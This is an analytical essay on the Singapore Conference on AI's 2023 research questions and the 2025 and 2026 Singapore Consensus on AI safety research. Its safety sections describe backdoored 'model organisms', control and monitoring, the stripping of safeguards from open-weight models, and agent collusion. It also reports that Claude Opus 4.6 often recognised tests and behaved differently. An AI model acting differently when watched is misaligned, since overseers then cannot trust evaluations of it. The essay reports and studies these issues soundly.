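Regulation is also one of the delegates' answers to Question 7. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Equitable Access, Control & Fair Competition* starts with the unequal distribution of the resources AI depends on, which are large amounts of computing power, advanced models and extensive data. The delegates worried about high prices, but also that the companies holding these resources can decide who gets access, whose languages the systems serve and which problems researchers work on. The companies' aims may differ from society's, for instance if they underrate a risk or neglect a useful application because it makes no money.

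The delegates proposed two remedies. One is to give more people access to the resources for building AI, so that new companies and institutions can enter. The other is to accept that some concentration will remain and limit its harm, through regulation or through norms such as openness about how models are made. Governments have long taken a similar approach to public utilities and telecommunications.

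The remedies can conflict, because every new developer of a powerful model also has to be supervised. Restricting access by vetting users, as Anthropic does for Mythos 5.2, may well prevent misuse, but it also gives one company a say over who can do certain kinds of research. The delegates recognised such trade-offs and wanted some things, such as personal and medical data, to stay closed, but they did not say whether powerful models should be.

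They looked for "chokepoints", places in the supply chain where intervention would have wide effects. For computing power, these included chip factories, chip designs and the tailoring of chips to particular laboratories. The US government has recently used its control over chips to narrow access rather than widen it. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it entirely loses access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. The story relies on unnamed sources, but it supports the focus on chokepoints by showing how much control over one resource can matter.

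Some American states are using public money to widen access to computing power for AI. In 2024 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, complained that large technology companies increasingly held the computing power AI needs, and that researchers and small companies were being left behind (Caribbean Life, *Hochul seeks to make NY a global leader in artificial intelligence*). New York responded with Empire AI, a consortium that gives researchers at the state's universities a shared supercomputer. Its latest machine cost $40 million and came fully into use in August 2026 (Governor Hochul's office, *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online*, 2026). California's SB 53 provides for a similar public cluster, CalCompute, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes as serving start-ups as well as researchers.

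Such machines are valuable for academic work, but they hardly affect the balance of power. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to spending more than $3 trillion on data centres, equipment, energy and leases, along with some unrelated items (The Next Web, October 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*). Some of the leases run for 30 years. Even spread evenly over that period, the total would be $100 billion a year, or 2,500 times the price of New York's new machine.

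The market for models looks more open. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and adapt it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led these models on an independent index in early December, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 2026). Companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash have adopted Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and easy to customise, according to a congressional report described in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026). The two Republican committee chairs behind the report regard the use of these models as a security risk and want American alternatives.

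One such alternative is Amazon's Ergo. On Amazon's own coding test, it passed 65% of tasks at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85% (The Rundown AI, December 2026, *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*). So a small company can now build a good product without buying access from the leading laboratories, but the free model it builds on may still come from a very large company.

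The delegates hoped for a mix of independent providers, both small and large. By the end of 2026 that mix exists among companies that adapt and sell AI, and to some extent among those that train it, but not among those that supply computing power. The delegates also hoped that large firms would be well regulated. The state laws make some progress on this, because their revenue thresholds put most of the burden on big companies. But those laws deal with catastrophes and do nothing about prices, refusals of access or a chipmaker's favouritism.

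### Data and disinformation

Data is the other chokepoint, and Question 2 is about how to share more of it without violating people's rights. SCAI's *Data Collection & Sharing* uses medicine as an example. A good model needs accurate and varied records from the local population, but hospitals must protect those records. One technique the delegates favoured is the trusted research environment, a secure system in which researchers can use sensitive data without taking copies away. They also wanted publicly funded datasets to be open and in standard formats, and common ways of describing where data came from. These proposals are practical, but they largely don't address the conflict over ownership. A company whose data gives it an advantage has little reason to share, however secure the system, and a government may insist on keeping its citizens' data at home. The delegates also suggested measuring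 the "friction of data flow", which could show whether technology or unwillingness is the bigger obstacle. Any such measure would need care, because some friction exists to protect privacy.

*Combating Mis/disinformation Campaigns*, the Singapore Conference on AI's paper on Question 10, proposes a digital identity system for tracing sources, outside monitors, and compulsory labels on AI-generated video until cameras can sign authentic images. In a report on an industry roundtable, AI Singapore (2026), the country's national AI programme, groups the options into blocking false content, slowing its spread, adding context and educating the audience. A campaign of videos predicting Singapore's economic collapse shows the limits of labelling. Marketing-Interactive describes an investigation that found at least ten coordinated channels, with accounts created minutes apart and identical scripts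 uploaded at the same moment. Some videos used an AI likeness of the dead investor Charlie Munger. A label would have exposed the fake Munger but not the false claims or the coordination. Checking timing and repetition is easier than checking facts and works in any language, which would help with the delegates' concern that detection tools are weak outside English. An identity system might also have exposed the network, but it would disadvantage people with good reasons for anonymity.

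### Science and brain-inspired designs

Question 4 has the clearest indicator of the twelve. In SCAI's *Solving Scientific Problems*, the delegates said a key sign of progress would be AI systems that solve theorems and apply to many areas of science. The mathematical half of this has happened. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry in algebra. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* explains that dozens of AI agents, directed by company staff, did the work in 24 days and exposed errors, most of them minor, in the published arguments.

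That work checked a theorem people had already proved. In November, OpenAI released AI solutions to two open problems. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts (November 2026) calls them the two big open problems in optimisation. One concerns linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under limits, such as what a factory should make from scarce materials. The AI found an efficient algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. The other solution disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path along the edges connects any two corners of a high-dimensional solid.

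Linear programming has uses across science and industry, so these results also partly meet the delegates' wish for breadth. But a better theoretical guarantee does not necessarily make practical software faster, and none of the results concerns carbon sequestration, seasonal climate prediction, human ageing or new materials, the applications the delegates named. Progress in mathematics is a poor guide to how soon progress in those areas will follow, because a computer can check a proof within hours or days, whereas a material has to be made and a treatment for ageing has to be tried on people for years.

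In biology, for example, Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool, after searching DNA databases for 21 hours. In early October nobody yet knew what the system did, and a scientist formerly at the University of Copenhagen said it was essentially the same as an unpublished finding by a team there (CNN, October 2026, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). Finding out what the enzymes do and whether they are useful will still take laboratory work.

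The delegates working on Question 5 expected further progress to need new kinds of AI. In SCAI's *Models & Architecture Derived From Natural Intelligence*, they argued that brains learn from fewer examples, adapt more easily and use far less energy. They suggested neuromorphic hardware, which imitates the brain by storing and processing information in the same place, and neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. However, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. This suggests that large gains did not require brain-like designs, although it is one company's account of one model, and neural networks themselves began as a loose imitation of the brain. The delegates' point about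 energy is still a good one, given that AI relies on trillions of dollars' worth of data centres.

### Education and social good

In SCAI's *Transforming Education*, the text of Question 8, the delegates imagined a tutor available to every student at any time, teachers freed from routine grading, and courses adjusted to each learner. They assumed that few unsolved scientific problems stood in the way, yet the first obstacle they listed was that AI makes things up. A false answer is especially harmful to a student who does not know enough to notice it. They also assumed that every student could have a phone and a television, although the places with the fewest teachers often have the worst connections. The text's main weakness is that it lists uses of AI in schools without naming a measure of learning, so a school could adopt all of them and still not know whether its pupils had learned more.

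On Question 11, the delegates advised governments and charities in SCAI's *A Framework For Effective AI Adoption For Social Good* to run a pilot, have it independently evaluated, for instance with a randomised trial, and expand only if it works better than the existing programme. They wanted AI companies to help pay, because charities often cannot afford such studies. *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, from J-PAL, the research centre where the delegate Iqbal Dhaliwal works, adds cheaper checks on the model itself. Developers compare its answers with reference answers, or score them for qualities such as relevance and empathy, then adjust the model and test it again. A trial is still needed, because a model can do well on these checks without improving anyone's health or schooling.

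Getting as far as a trial is often the hard part. *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025), based on interviews with people in the field, identifies organisational, communication, collaboration and operational problems as the main barriers to putting such systems into use. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) cites some projects that succeeded, including a system that helped Greece decide which arriving travellers to test for COVID-19 and another that improved how a food charity dispatched its volunteers. The delegates expected success to show in fewer abandoned products and failed pilots, but this indicator is risky because the easiest way to have fewer failed pilots is to evaluate them less strictly.

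## From twelve questions to the Singapore Consensus

The second Singapore Conference on AI, subtitled International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, took place on 26 April 2025. Delegates in 2023 could propose a question on anything to do with AI, but the organisers limited the 2025 conference to technical research on making AI safe and wanted participants to agree on which problems most needed work. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part. The resulting text, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), came out on 8 May.

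### The 2025 meeting

A planning committee of eight academics wrote the first draft. They were Yoshua Bengio and Tegan Maharaj of the Montreal research institute Mila; Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley; Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; Luke Ong of Singapore's Nanyang Technological University; and Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. They drew chiefly on the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI. Bengio chairs the report, and 33 governments back it. The committee also used research agendas from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and from Britain's AI Security Institute.

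The participants commented on the draft in writing and in person, and a team of five coordinated several rounds of revision. Two of the five worked for the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singapore government agency.

Starting from a draft made it possible to support the text with 148 references. But people who comment on a finished structure usually adjust it rather than replace it, so the committee's choices probably influenced the result more than any one participant's comments did.

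OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Chinese Academy of Sciences all had people there. Governments were much better represented than in 2023, with staff from the AI safety institutes of Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and from the European Union's AI Office. The list of contributors includes nobody from a US federal agency or an African institution.

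### Three areas of research

The Singapore Consensus organises the research around defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection so that the failure of one need not lead to disaster. The layers are assessing risk, developing trustworthy systems, and monitoring and intervening once a system is in use.

**Risk assessment** means finding out how severe and how likely a harm is. One priority in the Singapore Consensus is measurement precise enough to compare AI systems and to tell when one has crossed a danger threshold. A test can mislead because the model has learned a trick for passing it, because good laboratory results do not carry over to ordinary use, or because the test does not capture an abstract idea such as deception.

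Another priority is a secure way for outsiders to test a model. Ideally, the auditor could not copy the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and leak them, and the developer could not see the exact tests and prepare the model for them. The Singapore Consensus described this as technically possible, but nobody had worked out how much access each kind of test needs.

**Development** follows the usual steps of safety engineering. Engineers specify what a system should do, check that this is what people need, build the system, and verify that it meets the specification. Protecting open-weight models from tampering is especially hard. In 2025, a few dozen steps of additional training on harmful data could often undo the best protections.

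The Singapore Consensus also calls for more research with "model organisms", AI models that researchers deliberately make faulty, much as medical researchers give mice a disease. A researcher might train a model to misbehave only when it sees a secret trigger, then check whether a safety test catches it. The researcher already knows the model is faulty, so they can tell whether the test got it right. Still, a test that finds a planted fault may miss one that arose naturally in training.

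**Control** covers everything people do after a system's release to notice and limit harm. It includes monitoring how the system behaves and how people use it, stopping it if necessary, and tracking AI across society. The Singapore Consensus ends its section on control with a single paragraph on research into society's ability to withstand AI-related disruption.

### What remained of the twelve questions

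| | SCAI Questions (2023) | Singapore Consensus (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To find the questions whose answers would most help the world to benefit from AI | To find the technical research most needed to make AI safe |
| Scope | AI of any kind, with its governance, economics and uses | Mainly general-purpose AI, and no policy research |
| Participants | 42 invited experts | More than 100 people from 11 countries |
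| Method | Delegates made about 170 proposals, grouped them, voted and wrote the texts in three days | A committee wrote a draft, and participants commented on it over several rounds |
| Output | Twelve questions with assumptions, sub-questions and indicators of progress | A survey of research problems in three areas |

All four questions about how AI systems behave reappear in some form in the Singapore Consensus. Reliability (Question 1) becomes the engineering work of specifying, building and verifying systems. Testing (Question 12) makes up much of the risk assessment area, which also includes the thresholds from Question 9.

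The Singapore Consensus addresses a much narrower version of Question 6, on values. The 2023 delegates had asked who should decide which norms AI follows, but the 2025 document focuses more on how a developer could combine conflicting preferences, for example with methods borrowed from voting. It calls the underlying disagreement "fundamentally unsolvable". That is reasonable for a technical agenda, but a voting method is only as legitimate as the choice of who gets to vote, which was the harder part of the original question.

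Question 10, on disinformation, survives in part as research on watermarks and other ways of marking AI-generated content. The other seven questions largely drop out:

- **Governance (Question 3)** is missing by design, because the writers excluded policy research.
- **Access and competition (Question 7) and education (Question 8)** appear only in a list of AI's effects that researchers should measure.
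- **Data sharing (Question 2)** gives way to a different concern with data, which is how developers can keep harmful material out of training.
- **Science (Question 4), brain-inspired designs (Question 5) and social good (Question 11)** are not research priorities at all.

The 2025 participants may still have thought these questions important. They stated that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient for safety, and schools would be an unusual topic for a meeting on technical safety.

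The Consensus also dropped the indicators of progress, which is a more regrettable loss. It describes "frontiers" for future work but seldom explains how to tell whether researchers have succeeded. One exception is interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, for which it sets a testable goal of finding and fixing flaws better than simpler methods that treat the model as a black box.

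There is also no documented evidence that the Consensus developed from the SCAI Questions. Neither its text nor its references mention them. The Consensus names the International AI Safety Report as its inspiration and matches each of its own three chapters to a part of that report. The documented links to the 2023 conference are the host government, the conference series and a few people, such as He Ruimin, who directed the first conference and contributed to the 2025 text. Both groups were working on well-known problems, which is enough to explain why some topics are the same.

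### The 2026 version

Singapore held the next exchange on 18 and 19 May 2026. It had planned to present the exchange that February at a summit in India, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Minister Josephine Teo's Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026). More than 100 people from 13 countries took part, and the contributors now included staff of the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev were the lead writers of the result, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), dated July. It updates the 2025 text and traces the dialogue back to April 2025 rather than to the first conference in 2023.

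The largest structural change was the addition of societal resilience as a fourth area. The writers explained that growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. In cybersecurity, for instance, new models had increased the number of flaws people found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Finding a flaw helps defenders only if they repair it before an attacker uses it, so the writers called for faster ways to distribute repairs. They also wanted companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a dangerous virus, and countries to share reports of serious incidents. The new area takes up the 2023 delegates' question of how to recover when prevention fails, which had received little space in 2025.

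A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. One is least privilege, meaning that an agent gets only the permissions its task requires. An agent that books flights may need to read a calendar, but it doesn't need to delete files. Other principles require that people be able to trace an agent's actions to an identity and interrupt the agent while it is working. Some principles are much easier to put into practice than others, according to the report, and the ones for groups of agents are still largely a matter for research.

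A group of agents can fail even when each agent behaves acceptably on its own. One agent's mistake can spread to others, or agents working for competing companies can collude. Teo said in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* that she expected such systems to come up at the meeting. The new text discusses reputation systems and contracts for agents. The 2023 delegates had already asked, under Question 6, what rules should apply when AI agents deal with each other.

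The third addition concerns open-weight models, which the document estimated to be three to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A company that runs a closed model can filter requests and block users. Someone who has downloaded a model can switch the filters off, and nobody can recall the copies. The most promising protection is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. In one experiment the document cites, a model trained without text about biological hazards was more than ten times as resistant to learning the material later as models protected by methods applied after training. Attempts to make a finished model forget dangerous knowledge have done worse, and the best of them withstood only several hundred steps of training meant to restore it.

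But the Singapore Consensus does not recommend keeping all powerful models closed. It argues that open models spread power more widely and help safety researchers, that some models may be too dangerous to release openly, and that others could concentrate too much power if kept closed. It returns to Question 7's trade-off between openness and misuse, but comes no closer than the 2023 delegates did to a rule for deciding particular cases.

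They also described a problem that affects much of the work on testing. Some models can now tell when someone is testing them and behave differently. The evaluation company Apollo Research noticed this so often in Claude Opus 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. The writers suggested removing the clues that give a test away, but this may become harder as models improve and need fewer clues.

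Policy research was still outside the scope in 2026, but the writers added a guide that sorts the technical priorities by policy area, such as child safety and mental health. In their conclusion, they stated that researchers had known for years how to prevent some of the past year's prominent incidents, but that market incentives had not been enough to make companies do it. They also doubted that a lack of scientific progress was the main obstacle to managing AI's risks. If they are right, the governance question that the 2025 meeting set aside is at least as important as many of the research problems it included.

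### What "consensus" means

The word "consensus" suggests stronger agreement than the documents record. The 2025 contributors took part as individuals, and their views do not necessarily reflect those of their employers, so a Google DeepMind researcher's name on the list does not commit the company to anything. Neither version describes a vote or reports how many contributors supported a particular item. The writers looked for points of broad agreement in the comments they received, so the published text depends partly on their judgement of what counted as broad.

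The contributors agreed that certain problems deserve research. The organisers' web page, the Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, refers to areas that are "broadly agreed to be valuable". This is a fairly low bar, because people can agree to study a danger while disagreeing completely about how serious it is. The 2025 text notes that some experts consider a loss of human control over advanced AI implausible, while others consider it likely, and it treats this disagreement as a reason for more research.

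People also agree more easily on a long list than on a ranking. A researcher who cares mainly about cyberattacks has little reason to object to a paragraph on watermarks. The 2026 text reports a high level of agreement on priorities but concedes that not all contributors agreed on how to prioritise the research objectives. Funders therefore face the same difficulty as they did with the unranked questions of 2023, although the 2026 text does identify the research that recent events have made most urgent.

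Neither version is binding. No company promised to fund or adopt anything, and no government promised to change its laws. The agreement still has some value because researchers from Chinese and American institutions put their names to a text that treats loss of control as a proper subject for research. That makes the subject harder to dismiss as one country's worry.

The AI policy site of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a commentary on the 2025 text. *Strengthening global AI safety* welcomes the text as a shared research roadmap and argues that it will help ensure that countries develop their AI systems in line with international best practice. The first point is fair, but the second expects too much, because the text is mostly about unsolved problems for which there is no best practice yet.

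### Should rivals share safety research?

Companies and states that compete over AI have reasons to keep their research secret, but both versions of the Consensus call some safety research an "area of mutual interest". They argue that AI accidents and misuse can hurt everyone, including the competitors of whoever caused them, and that some safety knowledge gives its owner hardly any competitive advantage. A developer that shares such knowledge therefore loses little, and gains if its rivals have fewer accidents. The Consensus compares this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete to sell aircraft but collaborate on safety information.

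The clearest example in the 2026 text is a shared filter for removing child sexual abuse material and instructions for biological weapons from training data. No legitimate developer wants its model to learn from either, and a developer loses nothing by using the same filter as a competitor. A more ambitious example is hardware that lets a company prove what it is running on its chips without revealing how its model works. Countries could use it to check that others are keeping an agreement.

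The main objection is that safety research can also make AI more powerful. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it more useful, including to a rival's army. Cooperation can also reveal secrets. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui, Thurnherr et al., 2025) points out that tests for chemical, biological or nuclear abilities involve national security information that could leak to the other side. It concludes that each area of research needs its own assessment, and the Consensus relies on the paper for its argument.

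The 2025 text responds by limiting what rivals share. A company that finds that a new system could help criminals around the world has good reason to warn others so they can guard against it. But methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model may be too sensitive to share. The 2026 text adds that a developer could use scalable oversight, in which weaker AI systems or people with AI assistance supervise stronger systems, to build systems too capable for humans to monitor reliably. It also cautions against "safetywashing", or justifying work as safety research when it brings no net benefit to safety.

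This is a sensible reply, but the line is hard to maintain in practice. A rival may not believe a warning without evidence, and the evidence may reveal how the company got the model to do something dangerous. The stated premise that no country benefits when AI incidents occur or malicious actors gain new abilities is also too strong. A government that spies on its rival's computer networks may be content for them to stay vulnerable. The case for sharing is strongest for accidents and for crimes that every government wants to stop.

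The comparison with aircraft is also weak because a plane crash is nearly impossible to hide, whereas an AI company may be the only one to know that its model misbehaved. Companies may read each other's incident reports out of self-interest but still not write honest ones themselves. This is a reason to make reporting compulsory, as some American states have done.

### Funding and policy

The most direct evidence that the Consensus has influenced spending comes from its host. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Teo (2026) mentioned "offers of funding" for research projects that the Consensus prioritises, but did not name a funder or a sum. Teo also described an effort to connect the meeting's discussions with the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

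On the same day, Teo announced a programme to accredit independent AI testers. The AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) calls it the first of its kind in Asia. The programme is meant to give companies that use AI more confidence in the testers. Both versions of the Consensus favour independent testing, but Teo did not credit the Consensus for the programme, presenting it instead as part of Singapore's wider efforts to build trust in AI, alongside its existing testing tools.

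Singapore's leaders have since argued for cooperation between rivals in other settings. In September 2026 Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, argued that countries could find common ground on evaluation and incident reporting even if they regulate AI differently, according to Lee's *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026). A month later, at an online meeting of leaders hosted by Norway and Finland, Lawrence Wong, by then prime minister, proposed an international pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents. Wong wanted the lessons of a serious incident to reach other countries and companies, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). The scheme would put one of the Consensus's shared priorities into practice, but pooling incident reports is a much older idea, and Wong could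 easily have taken it from aviation.
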